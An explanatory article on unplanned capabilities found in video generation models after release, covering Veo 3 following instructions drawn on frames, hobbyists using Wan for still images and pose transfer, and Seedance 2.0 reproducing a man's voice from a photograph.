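# Unplanned capabilities of video generation models found after release

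## How video generators work and what counts as an unplanned capability

A video generation model is a neural network that produces a video clip, often with sound, from a written description, a picture or another clip. OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance and Alibaba's Wan are well-known examples, and people use them for advertising, film effects and game animation. The clips are short. Seedance 2.5 makes clips of up to 30 seconds, according to Kobsik (*ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*, 2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which came out in November 2026, makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型*, 2026).

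An unplanned capability is something that users find a video generator can do after its release, but that its developers neither explicitly trained it to do nor announced. For example, Google's Veo 3 follows instructions drawn on the first frame. Judging whether an ability is unplanned takes some knowledge of how generators work, because a commercial generator has several parts and more than one of them could be the source of the ability.

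### From noise to a clip

Most video generators whose designs are public share the same architecture. *FrameForge* (2026), a paper on using video models to make still images, describes it as a compression network paired with a diffusion transformer. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's model, gives the fullest public account.

The compressing network, a variational autoencoder, has an encoder that turns a video into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into a video. Wan's encoder shrinks a clip about 4 times in duration and 8 times each in height and width, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining point. A typical high-resolution training clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels holds about 224 million colour values, while its latent holds about 4.8 million numbers, or about 1/46 as many. Without this compression, training on video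 would take far more computation.

The second network works only on latents. It is a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise and generates new output by cleaning up random noise in many small steps. It is also a transformer, the design behind language models. This design lets the network use information from the whole input when processing each piece. Wan splits the latent into small patches, about 75,600 for the clip above, and the transformer processes them as a language model processes words.

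Training repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The training program takes the latent of a real clip, $x_1$, and a block of pure random noise of the same size, $x_0$. It picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the clean clip. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a caption of the clip, and must output the direction from the noise $x_0$ to the clip $x_1$, which is $v = x_1 - x_0$. The training program measures the squared difference between the network's output and the true $v$, and adjusts the network to make that difference smaller. The formula has no term for faces, mazes, speech or any other task. The network learns about these only insofar as doing so helps it predict the clean clip from the noisy mixture.

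To make a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and runs the network around 50 times. Each run, called a denoising step, turns a noisy draft of the clip into a slightly less noisy one, and the decoder converts the last draft into pixels. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step works on all the frames at once, rather than drawing them one after another, so the end of the clip takes shape together with the beginning. A video can therefore show a problem being solved move by move even though the network did not work it out in that order.

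Sound can be generated in the same way. *Veo*, Google's technical report on Veo 3, describes a separate autoencoder for the soundtrack and a single transformer that denoises sound and picture together. Not every current model is known to work this way. Google DeepMind describes Gemini Omni Flash only as "transformer-based" in the model's May 2026 model card, a short public fact sheet, and does not mention diffusion.

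### Captions and pictures as conditions

Denoising alone would produce plausible clips with no control over what they show. Developers control the content through conditioning, which means giving the network extra information at every denoising step. In Wan, a text encoder converts the caption into a list of vectors, which the transformer uses as it denoises the latent.

Captions from web pages are usually too thin to train a video generator, so Alibaba's engineers trained a separate model to write detailed ones. They gave it datasets for counting objects, reading text in images, naming camera angles and telling left from right. Google used its Gemini language models for the same job. Such choices matter when judging what a generator was trained to do. Wan, for example, can put legible Chinese writing into a video because Alibaba's engineers produced hundreds of millions of training images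 by printing Chinese characters on a white background. Someone who didn't know this might be surprised to find the ability in a system built to imitate footage.

A user can also condition the video on a picture. In first-frame conditioning, that picture becomes the opening frame. Wan's image-to-video version receives the picture followed by blank frames, along with a mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros that marks which frames to keep and which to generate. The mask also lets the model continue an existing clip or fill in the frames between a given first and last one, and Alibaba deliberately trained it on those tasks. The mask does not distinguish instructions from scenery. If the picture contains an arrow or a written note, the network receives those marks in the same form as the trees and faces around them.

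Newer models take more kinds of input. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) states that ByteDance's open platform accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips per request, plus text. No developer can test every combination of these. ByteDance's team notes that most models officially support only a few such tasks, which leaves users to find the limits by trial and error.

### The product around the network

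Few users use the video network directly. They type into a web page or send a request to a company's server, and other software acts on the request before and after the network does. *AttentionBender* (2026), a paper on using a model's inner workings as artistic material, compares the February 2025 interfaces of Sora, Veo and Runway. All three were built around a text box and completely hid the generation process.

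The most important hidden part is the prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or changes the user's text before the video model receives it. Developers add one because users write short prompts, while the training captions were long. Alibaba uses its language model Qwen2.5-Plus, instructed to add detail without changing the meaning, give the subject some natural movement, and arrange the text like a training caption. One example in the Wan report starts with a single sentence about a camera following a motorboat that chases dolphins. The rewritten version describes a driver in a life jacket and safety helmet, with "a focused and excited expression", and a few white clouds in the distance. Someone who saw only the finished video would probably assume that the video model had added the helmet, although it came from the rewriter.

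Google's rewriter is harder to inspect. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the rewriter can add a description of the video, camera motions, transcription and sound effects. Users see the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. The page's instructions for turning the rewriter off cover only Veo 2. An older Chinese version, Google Cloud's *关闭提示重写器*, lists a Veo 3 preview among the models that have the rewriter on by default.

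Other parts of the product block things the model can do. Google filters harmful output from Veo. Google DeepMind states that Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video, but that the company is restricting this for now. A user testing the product could wrongly conclude that the model lacks this ability.

All this makes it hard to tell from a video which part of the system was responsible for it. If a user uploads an unfinished Sudoku and gets back a video in which the right digits appear, the video network may have worked them out, or the rewriter may have solved the puzzle and put the digits into the prompt for the network to draw. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, met this problem when they tested Veo 3 at Google DeepMind. They think the rewriter probably solved their Sudokus, and they treat the rewriter and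 video model as a single black box. For several other tasks, including mazes, they checked whether the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could find the solution from the picture by itself, and it could not do so reliably. This is only indirect evidence against the rewriter as the source, because the check tested a language model working alone and not the text that the rewriter actually sent.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make the question much easier to answer because an investigator can run the video network without any rewriter, or change one part and leave the rest alone.

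### Three questions to ask of each case

Whether a capability counts as unplanned depends on whether the developers trained the model for it, whether they knew of it or announced it, and who found it and when.

Training is the hardest of these to establish from outside. A developer trains for a task explicitly by choosing data, an objective or an extra round of training with that task in mind, as Alibaba did with Chinese characters. But a huge collection of videos also contains much that nobody chose. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to paint each object in a picture a flat colour and fade out the background. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.74 when asked for a green background and 0.66 when asked for a white one. They suggest that the difference may come from green screens, which are common in video production. If so, the training data contained something close to the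 task, but the ability still counts as unplanned because nobody had planned to teach it.

A company's announcements are easier to check because they are dated. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card*, published on 23 May 2025, describes a system that makes video with sound from text or an image. Google lists quality tests on 1,003 prompts for video, 527 for video with sound and 355 pairs of image and text. It also reports safety tests on subjects such as cybersecurity and self-replication. It does not mention solving mazes or tracing the edges of objects. This is good evidence that Google had not announced those abilities, but much weaker evidence that nobody at Google knew of them. Google also says that Veo 3 follows "simple and complex instructions", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any ability a user might later discover.

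The finder may be a customer, an outside researcher or someone on the developer's staff. The date of the finding matters because companies keep training and replacing their models. Once an ability is well known, a developer can train for it, so its presence in the next version proves little about the original.

### Words for what a model can do

A model does a task zero-shot when it works from an instruction, with no examples or further training. With in-context learning, the prompt includes examples of the task, which improve the model's performance without changing its weights. Most of the surprising abilities of video generators are zero-shot, since a user normally provides only a prompt and perhaps a picture.

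Elicitation is the search for prompts, inputs or settings that bring out an ability a model already has. One example is the switch from a white background to a green one, which involved no change to Veo 3 itself. A failed attempt is poor evidence that a model cannot do something, since a different wording might have worked.

Success also depends on chance, because a diffusion model starts from fresh random noise each time, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Researchers account for this by reporting pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model gets three attempts at each of four mazes. It solves the first maze every time, the second only on its second attempt, the third only on its third, and the fourth never. It solved one of the four mazes on its first attempt, so pass@1 is 25%, and three of the four within three attempts, so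 pass@3 is 75%.

A model can have a high pass@k and still fail on most attempts. Wiedemer and colleagues report a pass@10 of 78% for Veo 3 on mazes laid out in a 5 × 5 grid. A model that randomly solved any such maze on one attempt in seven would score about the same. This hardly matters for showing that an ability exists, provided that the model could not get the right answer by luck. Ten coin flips would include a correct answer to a yes-or-no question more than 99.9% of the time. Pass@1 is the better measure for someone who wants to rely on the ability, because a user with ten videos still has to work out which one is right.

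"Emergent" is the most confusing of these terms because researchers use it in two senses. In the broad sense, an ability is emergent if it appears without anyone having trained for it directly. Wiedemer and colleagues use it this way when they call Veo 3's perceptual skills emergent. In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, though researchers dispute whether such abilities appear as suddenly as they seem to. Testing the broad claim requires knowing what went into training, while testing the narrow one requires comparing models of different sizes. For example, Veo 3 solves far more mazes than Veo 2, but Google gives no parameter count for Veo 3 in its technical report or model card, so the improvement can't be attributed to size.

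### Two precedents at OpenAI

Developers had been surprised by their own image and video models before. In January 2021, OpenAI's *DALL·E* introduced a 12-billion-parameter network that made images from captions. It was a transformer, not a diffusion model, and produced an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. OpenAI's researchers found that with the right prompt it could also do several kinds of image-to-image translation, turning a given picture into an altered version. They wrote that they "did not anticipate that this capability would emerge" and had not changed the network or the training to encourage it. The finding led them to try the model on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual IQ test.

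Developers seldom give outsiders such a clear statement about training. Still, DALL·E's ability does not meet the definition of an unplanned capability, because OpenAI announced it in the same post that introduced the model.

The second case is Sora. *Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, February 2024) describes abilities that appeared when OpenAI trained video models at large scale. People and objects kept their positions in three-dimensional space as the camera moved, and often reappeared after being hidden from view. A painter's brushstrokes stayed on the canvas. If the prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora could render the game's world while controlling a player with a basic strategy. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" because nobody had built special components for objects or three-dimensional space into the network.

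That wording suggests the narrow sense of "emergent", but the published evidence for it is thin. The report shows sample videos improving as OpenAI used more computing power for training, but it includes no test of object permanence or Minecraft play across models of different sizes. OpenAI also withheld the details of the model, so outsiders could not check how much Minecraft footage Sora had learned from. As with DALL·E, the developers made the discovery themselves and published it when they presented the model.

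## Veo 3 follows instructions drawn on the first frame

In July 2025 Google Labs, which runs Google's experimental products, posted that it had "discovered" a new way to direct Veo 3: users of Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, could draw or write instructions on a clip's first frame, and the model would follow them. The investor Justine Moore showed a clip in which a cat acted out written notes, and said that Google had not added the ability.

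Flow had come out in May. Its Frames to Video mode uses first-frame conditioning. An early Google guide, *5 tips for getting started with Flow*, recommends this mode for controlling a shot's composition. The guide advises users to describe the action and camera movement in a detailed text prompt, and does not mention drawing on the picture.

Veo 3 had also only just begun to accept pictures in Flow. Google's changelog for the tool (2026) has an entry for 1 July 2025 headed "You can now make your images talk with Veo 3". Until then, customers had made more than 40 million videos from text prompts, according to Thurrott's *Google Brings Veo 3 Image-to-Video Generation Capabilities to Flow*. So people found Veo 3's ability to follow drawn instructions only a few weeks after they could first upload a picture.

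### Marking up a picture

The user opens a picture in an image editor and writes a short command, such as "turn right", next to each subject. An arrow can show which subject a command applies to or which way the subject should move. If the order matters, the user numbers the commands. The user then adds the marked picture to Flow as the first frame and writes a short text prompt asking the model to remove the marks and follow the instructions.

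Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *In-Video Instructions*, studied this method in Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and Alibaba's open-weight Wan 2.2. They normally used the same text prompt for every picture: "Follow the instructions step by step." The prompt doesn't describe the scene, so the specific actions in the video must come from the picture. In one example, two birds fly away while a third, which has no command, stays where it is. In another, a seal jumps into the water, swims to the shore and moves to a marked spot.

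The main advantage of drawing an instruction on the frame is that it can be placed right at its target. A typed prompt has to identify the target in words, for example as the third object from the left, and video models often pick the wrong one. Researchers had already steered video models with sketches, boxes and drawn paths, but they usually had to adapt the model to accept these as a separate kind of input. With Veo 3, the marks are part of the picture, and the model needs no further training.

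The method often fails to remove the marks from the video, so the user has to edit them out. Even a successful clip starts with them, because the marked picture is the opening frame. Fang and colleagues also saw marks become covered up as a clip went on, and suggest that the models have already learned to suppress them. They recommend explicitly asking the model to remove the marks in the text prompt.

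That request may not be enough, because video models tend to keep what they are shown. *WorldDraft* (Hou, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video models with rough computer animations and text describing how the objects should look. When the colours or materials in the animation contradicted the text, the wrong appearance remained in up to 64% of cases. The same tendency probably makes a typed request to erase an arrow less reliable.

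Wiedemer and colleagues also found that Veo 3 may move the camera or animate people when the user wanted only one change, and that it often keeps altering a scene after finishing the task. They advise asking for a static camera and, when the aim is to edit a still image, for instant changes.

### How often it works

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, including editing from doodles, for which the whole text prompt was "Changes happen instantly." All 12 attempts at this task succeeded. Veo 3 also succeeded on every attempt at several other tasks, such as sharpening a blurred picture.

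This is good evidence that the ability exists, but weaker evidence that it is reliable. The researchers judged the videos themselves, and all 12 attempts used the same picture and prompt, so the results show how much success depends on the random noise, not how well the method works on other pictures. Twelve attempts is also a small sample, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 about once in every 20 sets.

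In the same study, Veo 3 could not consistently follow arrows drawn on balls to show which way they should move, or paths drawn for cars to follow out of the frame. This looks surprising next to the result above. Letting the model remove the marks before starting the movement did not help, although this is essentially the method that Google Labs had promoted.

Fang and colleagues had more success with Veo 3.1, their default model. They counted how many instructions the model followed in only one test, which used a street scene with three cars and gave each car a different command. They made 24 videos with the commands on the picture and 24 with typed prompts, and people judged the results.

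| Command | Commands on the picture | Typed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Back up | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Turn right | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| Stop | 95.8% | 58.3% |

Commands written on the frame did better than typed prompts in every row, but the success rates vary widely. The car that had to back up had another vehicle right behind it, and the researchers think the model was strongly biased toward making it drive forward. It backed up in only five of the 24 videos, so at most five can have followed all three commands. With the typed prompt, it backed up in two videos, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The difference for "stop" is much less likely to be chance.

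Several things could explain why Fang and colleagues got better results than Google DeepMind's researchers. One is the model, since Gallegos and Iljic (2025), in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow*, say that Veo 3.1 follows prompts more closely and makes better video from pictures. Another is that the balls and cars in the Google DeepMind test had only arrows or paths, while Fang and colleagues usually combined arrows with words. Selection may also matter, because Fang and colleagues show successful examples of arrows, curves and changes of pose but give no success rates for them. Clips on social media are even more selective, since few people post failed attempts.

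### The evidence that nobody planned it

Most of the evidence is public statements. Google Labs's use of the word "discovered" is some evidence that the capability was unplanned, because it comes from the company that made the model, but a surprising discovery is also good publicity. Moore, an outside investor, had no way of knowing what Google had trained Veo 3 on. It's also unclear who found the capability first. Google Labs presented the discovery as its own, while BGR's *Google Flow Has New AI Features To Improve Your Filmmaking Process* credits "some users" without naming them.

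Wiedemer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are a better source. They write that Veo 3 was neither trained nor adapted for the wide range of tasks they report. But they thank the Veo team as a separate group, so they may not know first-hand how the model was trained. Their claim also doesn't rule out that the training videos happened to include people drawing on pictures.

Google's product announcements also suggest that Veo 3 was not deliberately trained to follow drawn instructions. When Gallegos and Iljic introduced Veo 3.1 on 15 October 2025, they listed Flow's tools for controlling a video, including start and end frames and a new tool for inserting objects, but did not mention drawing. Google's changelog records a drawing tool for Flow six days later. If Google had deliberately trained Veo 3 to follow drawn instructions, it would be odd to leave such a marketable feature out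 of its announcements for five months. It is fairly clear that the ability was unannounced at release and rather likely that it was untrained, but only the training data, which Google has not published, could settle whether it was trained.

### What could be reading the marks

One possible explanation is that Veo 3 learned from sports analysis, whiteboard lessons and software tutorials, which are common on the web and often show somebody marking a picture that then changes. By training to predict such clips, a network could learn that an arrow next to an object often comes before movement in that direction. Veo 3's better results with green backgrounds, which may come from green-screen footage, suggest that it picks up conventions from video production in this way. Footage of people drawing is probably not the whole explanation, though, because bare arrows are among the most common marks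 in it and they did not work well in Google DeepMind's test.

The ability might also come from learning to read. Captions for training videos can include the words visible in the clip, which would teach a network to connect the shapes of letters with their meaning. This would explain why written notes seem to work better than arrows. Veo 3's reading has limits, though. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked it to highlight the word CHEAT in a grid of letters, it highlighted letters at random.

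The third possibility is that a language model reads the notes. Google designed Flow to use its Gemini language models alongside Veo (Hume, Carey and Iljic, *Meet Flow*). If Veo's prompt rewriter has access to the image, it could turn a note beside a cat into an ordinary sentence about what the cat does, and the video network would not have to read the note itself.

Wiedemer and colleagues' check with Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't help here because reading a short note is easy for a language model, unlike solving a maze from a picture.

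The three-car example is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a rewriter merely converts the notes into text. In that case, the results should resemble those from a typed prompt, but they were better. This suggests that the position of each note reaches the video network through the picture. However, a rewriter might have written a clearer prompt than the researchers did, which could also explain the better results.

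An investigator could settle the matter, at least for Wan 2.2, by giving it marked pictures without a rewriter and counting how many commands it carries out. Fang and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 but don't say whether they used a rewriter. They printed each command as a caption above the picture and compared the results with those from typed prompts, using six measures from VBench, a standard set of tests for video generators. Most scores were close. For Wan 2.2, smoothness of motion was 0.979 with the caption and 0.980 with the typed prompt. But the measures cover such things as flicker, image quality and amount of movement, not whether the commanded action happened.

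*UniVideo* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) shows that a language model can do this job. The system joins Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images and video, to HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter video generator. The language model examines the marked picture and plans the video. A small network then converts the language model's internal representation into a form the generator can use to guide denoising. The generator also receives the picture directly so that it can preserve fine detail.

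The researchers kept the language model unchanged and trained only the connecting network and the generator. Their list of training tasks includes making videos from text and from images, and editing videos and images, but not following drawn annotations. They describe the results with annotations as zero-shot. So the developers did not train the system on examples of drawn instructions, even though they planned for people to use them.

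Wei and colleagues say that the generator could not handle such prompts alone. They support this with a few example videos and no success rates, and they did not test the generator on annotated pictures with the language model removed. On other tasks, they tried the reverse and gave the picture only to the language model. Human raters' average score for keeping subjects recognisable, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.18, so the generator evidently needs to receive the picture directly. UniVideo therefore shows that a language model can interpret the marks while the picture supplies their location. This would also fit the results with the three cars, but UniVideo does not show that Veo 3 works this way.

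Several of the researchers belong to Kuaishou's Kling team, so Kuaishou was working on drawn instructions at about the time Fang and colleagues tested Kling 2.5. This makes Kling a less convincing example of an unplanned ability than Veo 3.

### From trick to feature

Google turned this technique into a feature in about three months, listing it in the changelog on 21 October 2025 under the heading "Doodle on your images". *4 ways to refine your content in Flow* (Ahluwalia, 2025) presents the feature as a replacement for writing the perfect prompt and notes that users no longer need a separate editing app to make the marks.

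It is unclear whether this feature relies on the ability people found in July. According to Tom's Guide's *I just tried Flow's 4 new AI editing tools*, Flow interprets the doodles through Frames to Video, as in the original trick. Ahluwalia writes that Flow incorporates them into "your final frame", which could also mean that an image editor redraws the picture before Veo animates it. Flow included such an editor by then, Google's Nano Banana. Neither account identifies which model processes the doodles.

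Drawing has since become a common way to control Google's products, though often for still images. Mathrubhumi reported that the Gemini app lets users circle, highlight or sketch on the part of a picture they want Nano Banana to change. Google's *New ways to create and refine content in Flow*, which introduced a redesign in February 2026, describes drawing on images to show what should change, and using a lasso to select an area before typing a request such as "remove the man". Nano Banana is built into this version of Flow, so a user who draws on a picture there may not be testing the video model.

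In May 2026, Google added a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, to Flow. Roman (2026) writes in *New agents, mobile apps and Gemini Omni for Google Flow* that it "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". If Omni Flash follows a handwritten note, that is therefore weak evidence of what Veo 3 could do without a language model.

Hou and colleagues automated the drawing to help video models turn rough animations into realistic footage without losing objects or mixing up their colours. A language model picks out the important objects, and a second model locates them in the first frame. Software then draws small brackets around each object, tinted with the colour or texture it should have, and leaves the other frames unchanged. The researchers report that this helped models preserve both the movement and the requested appearance without any retraining. They attribute this to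 the way video models naturally carry the look of the first frame into later ones. If so, a red bracket can help turn a ball red even if the model does not treat the bracket as an instruction.

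## Users turn the Wan video model into an image generator

Google has not published Veo 3's training data, so outsiders have to infer from its announcements whether the company planned for the model to follow drawn instructions. Alibaba's plans for Wan are much easier to check because the company released the model's trained parameters and a long technical report. In 2025, hobbyists running Wan 2.1 and 2.2 on their own computers began recommending the model for an unexpected use, making still images by setting the clip length to one frame. Some preferred these images to the output of dedicated image models.

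### A clip of one frame

To make an image with Wan, a user only has to load the model, set the number of frames to 1 and type a description. Stable Diffusion Art's *Wan 2.2 text-to-image (workflow included)* explains how to do this in ComfyUI, a free program in which users build a generator by connecting its parts on screen.

Hobbyists usually compared the results with Flux, a family of image generators. In the online discussion *Time to ditch SDXL?*, one user argued that Wan 2.1 made the best images of any open model. The user liked that they had none of the usual "AI slop" look, and reported making 1920 × 1280 pictures in 15 to 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. By August, the claim had appeared in advertising. *Image Better Than FLUX!?* (2025), a promotional page for a website that offers Wan 2.2, presented the one-frame setting as a reason to sign up.

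The blog Diffusion Doodles was more sceptical. Its author tested Wan 2.2 with several prompts previously used with Flux.1 Krea. The people in Wan's images looked natural but seemed pasted onto their backgrounds, and a portrait of a punk woman kept coming out with a double head. The anime and watercolour pictures were surprisingly good, but the author found the share of good images too low for regular use.

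Part of the disagreement probably comes from settings. Stable Diffusion Art found that Wan 2.2 makes good images only within a narrow range of settings. The program's default sampler, the rule for getting from one noisy draft to the next, did poorly. Images needed at least 20 denoising steps, and bodies became deformed in images wider than 1,344 pixels. Diffusion Doodles used only eight steps, with add-ons meant to make that enough, and made some images at 1920 × 1536 pixels.

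One tutorial lists feet and toes among Wan's weaknesses, but a reader who ran its prompts through Wan and two versions of Flux reported that only Wan drew a sunbather's feet correctly. None of these people ran a blind comparison or counted successes over a large set of prompts. Their reports show that Wan can make attractive stills and that some users prefer them, but not that it is generally better than Flux.

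### Why one frame is enough

A video model can work on a single frame only if its compression network accepts a one-frame clip and its diffusion transformer can process it. Alibaba's engineers made sure that Wan met both conditions.

Wan's compressor groups frames in fours, except for the first frame, which it shrinks in height and width but not in time. *Wan* says this is "to better handle the image data". The compressor is also causal, which means that later frames cannot affect how it encodes earlier ones. It therefore encodes the first frame of every clip as it would a single still image, even when 80 more frames follow.

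The transformer then divides the latent into patches, or tokens. If $T$ is the number of frames after the first, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels, the number of tokens is

$$L = \left(1 + \frac{T}{4}\right) \times \frac{H}{16} \times \frac{W}{16}$$

For an 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720, $T$ is 80, which gives 21 × 45 × 80 tokens. For a single frame at the same resolution, $T$ is 0, which gives 1 × 45 × 80 tokens.

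| At 1280 × 720 | 81-frame clip | Single frame |
|---|---|---|
| Latent frames | 21 | 1 |
| Tokens | 75,600 | 3,600 |
| Relative work in the linear layers | 21 | 1 |
| Relative work in attention | 441 | 1 |

The last two rows follow from how the transformer's computation grows with the number of tokens. Its linear layers process each token separately, so their computation grows in proportion to that number. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number. This is why a computer that takes minutes to make a five-second clip can make a still image fairly quickly.

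The transformer can handle a single frame because Alibaba trained it on still images before video. Alibaba first trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 to generate images 256 pixels across from captions. Long clips would have slowed this early training and made it unstable, while images could teach the network how words relate to shapes with less computation. Alibaba then trained it on images and five-second clips together, in three stages of increasing resolution. A single frame is therefore one of the most common lengths in Wan's training, and probably more common than ten or twenty frames.

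### What Alibaba had already announced

Alibaba listed still images as a function of Wan from the start. Wan-AI's *Wan2.1-T2V-14B* (2025), the download page for the main text-to-video model, dates the release to 22 February 2025 and lists "Text-to-Image" among five things that Wan 2.1 does well. The page still describes the technical report as "coming soon", so the list very likely predates the report's publication in March, although Alibaba could have edited the page later.

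In a short section of the report on image generation, Alibaba writes that its image dataset was nearly ten times as large as its video dataset, and shows sample portraits, designs and product photographs. It calls Wan's image generation "exceptional" but does not compare it with dedicated image models. The engineers also relied on still images when designing the system. To choose a text encoder, for example, they trained smaller versions of Wan to make images from text and compared the results.

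Alibaba also published instructions for making images with Wan 2.1 on the page for a related model released in May, Wan-AI's *Wan2.1-VACE-1.3B* (2025). According to the page, Wan 2.1 can do this because Alibaba trained it on both images and video. One of the example commands sets the number of frames to 1.

Wan-AI's *Wan2.2-T2V-A14B*, published with Wan 2.2 on 28 July 2025, lists only video tasks and no longer mentions image generation. Someone who started with Wan 2.2 and read only this page would have had no reason to expect it to generate images. But Alibaba almost certainly still trained the model to do so. According to the page, Alibaba trained Wan 2.2 on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more videos than Wan 2.1. If Alibaba counted both versions in the same way, images still outnumbered videos by about nine to one.

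Users therefore rediscovered a planned capability, since Alibaba had trained Wan 2.1 to generate single frames and had announced it. Their surprise probably came from how they learned about the model. Alibaba promoted Wan as a video generator and mentioned images only as one item in a list, and most hobbyists used ready-made video workflows. Stable Diffusion Art credits the quality of the stills to Wan's training on diverse videos, but Alibaba's report gives a more obvious reason, which is that the model was also trained to generate single frames.

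Counting rediscoveries as unplanned capabilities would make video generators look less predictable than they are. Anyone who read Alibaba's list in February 2025 could have predicted that Wan would make still images, whereas Google's model card for Veo 3 gave readers no reason to expect that it would follow notes written on a picture.

Wan 2.2 was already known to be able to generate still images, but the hobbyists learned some things that Alibaba had not published. They worked out which samplers and step counts gave good stills, and they compared the results with Flux.

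### Borrowing a pose from another picture

A technique from May 2026 is a better candidate for an unplanned capability. It makes Wan 2.2's image-to-video model put a character from one picture into the pose of a different character in another picture. Its inventor described it in a post on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum, and the Telegram channel rStableDiffusion copied the post.

The technique relies on a mode that users already knew. As Stable Diffusion Art's *Wan 2.2 First Last Frame Video* explains, a user can fix both the first and the last frame of a clip and have Wan generate the frames between them. For the pose technique, the first frame shows the character the user wants to pose, and the last shows somebody else in the desired pose. The written prompt divides the clip into four parts:

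1. The character stands still.
2. The character moves into the pose, which the prompt describes as a series of simple movements.
3. The character freezes, and the prompt announces that the "scene transitions into another scene".
4. The character's body turns into the person in the last frame.

The user then looks through the 80 frames Wan generates and keeps one in which the character has taken the pose but has not yet started to change into the other person.

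The inventor tried this because image editors often changed a character's style or proportions, while video models kept them steady. When Alibaba's engineers refined Wan 2.1 for animating pictures, they kept only clips whose later frames resembled the first. A network trained on such clips learns to preserve a character's appearance, which is a likely reason for the steadiness.

The post gives little evidence. It shows two successful examples, a comparison with other tools, and one failure that the inventor fixed. It does not report a success rate or how many attempts the inventor discarded.

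It's also unclear how much of the pose comes from the second picture. In one example, the prompt tells the woman to turn left, kneel and put her left hand on her head, and a video model might manage much of that from the words alone. The failed attempt suggests that the picture may matter. The person in the last frame wore black, and Wan got the position of a gun right but not the pose. The inventor used an image editor, Flux.2, to turn that person into a white wireframe figure, and the next attempt went much better. But the inventor had also updated the prompt, which may explain some of the improvement. A fairer test would run the same prompts many times with the reference picture and many times with an unrelated last frame, and count how often the pose matched.

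It is harder to say whether Alibaba planned for this than it is with stills. Alibaba trained Wan 2.1 to fill in the frames between two given pictures, and deliberately included more clips whose first and last frames differed greatly, but it did not list copying a pose between characters among the uses of this mode. It did want Wan to handle poses, and trained a separate extension, VACE, to take them as input. ComfyUI's *Wan2.2 Fun Control* describes another version of Wan that takes a pose from a specially prepared control video. The inventor got a similar result for still pictures without either tool, by combining Wan's existing abilities to follow a description of movement and to turn one picture into another. Nobody seems to have planned that combination, but it is a smaller step beyond the training than reading handwritten notes would be.

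### What open weights change

People who use Veo 3 through Google's website can change the prompt, the pictures and the settings Google offers. Wan's users can change almost everything else too, which gives them many more ways to find unplanned abilities. Wan 2.2, for instance, consists of two networks of about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early denoising steps, which set the overall layout, and the other adds detail in the later steps. A Stable Diffusion Art tutorial recommends giving most of the steps to the second network when making still images. One of its readers had stopped using the first network entirely and was happy with the images.

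Users can also easily rule out the prompt rewriter as the source of an ability, because Alibaba's software rewrites prompts only if the user turns this on. Researchers later ruled out the rewriter for Wan 2.5 by switching it off. A downloaded model does not change, so anyone can repeat an experiment on the same version years later, which is impossible once a company replaces a model that runs only on its servers.

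Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Alibaba's licence allows this, and hobbyists share the results widely. Many of these are LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing it. Some modifications add a new ability. UniAnimate-DiT, for example, is a version of Wan 2.1 trained specifically to animate pictures of people. A video made with such a version shows what the extra training achieved, and may not be evidence of what the model Alibaba released can do.

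Even modifications made for other reasons can make it unclear what the original model can do. Diffusion Doodles used two LoRAs to speed up Wan 2.2, and these may have caused some of the faults in the pictures or hidden others. The inventor of the pose technique shared a workflow with a note recommending a fine-tuned version of Wan 2.2, but the post does not say whether that version produced the examples. If it did, the ability to copy a pose might have come from the fine-tuning, or the fine-tuning may only have made the pictures look better. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could test this by running the same pictures and prompts through Alibaba's original weights.

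## Seedance 2.0 gives a man his own voice from a photograph

In February 2026 the Chinese video maker Pan Tianhong reported that Seedance 2.0 had turned a photograph of his face into a video in which he spoke in a voice very close to his own. An ability like this could be used for fraud, and ByteDance restricted the product almost immediately. Outsiders can't check his report by rerunning the original weights, as they can with Alibaba's Wan, because ByteDance keeps the weights of Seedance 2.0 private.

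### A week in February

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 for small-scale testing on Saturday 7 February, according to HK01's *Seedance 2.0一夜爆红 字節跳動新AI有多恐怖？* (2026). Testers used it through ByteDance's own products, including the video site Jimeng and the AI app Doubao. On Monday 9 February, Pan, who goes by Tim, posted a nine-minute review in which he used the word "terrifying" six times. He founded the video channel MediaStorm and has tens of millions of followers.

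CGTN quotes him as saying that he uploaded only his face and "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face". In its translation, he gave the model no recording and no text of any kind. In HK01's slightly narrower wording, he gave it no voice file and no relevant prompt, and did not say who was in the picture, which would allow for a typed description of the scene.

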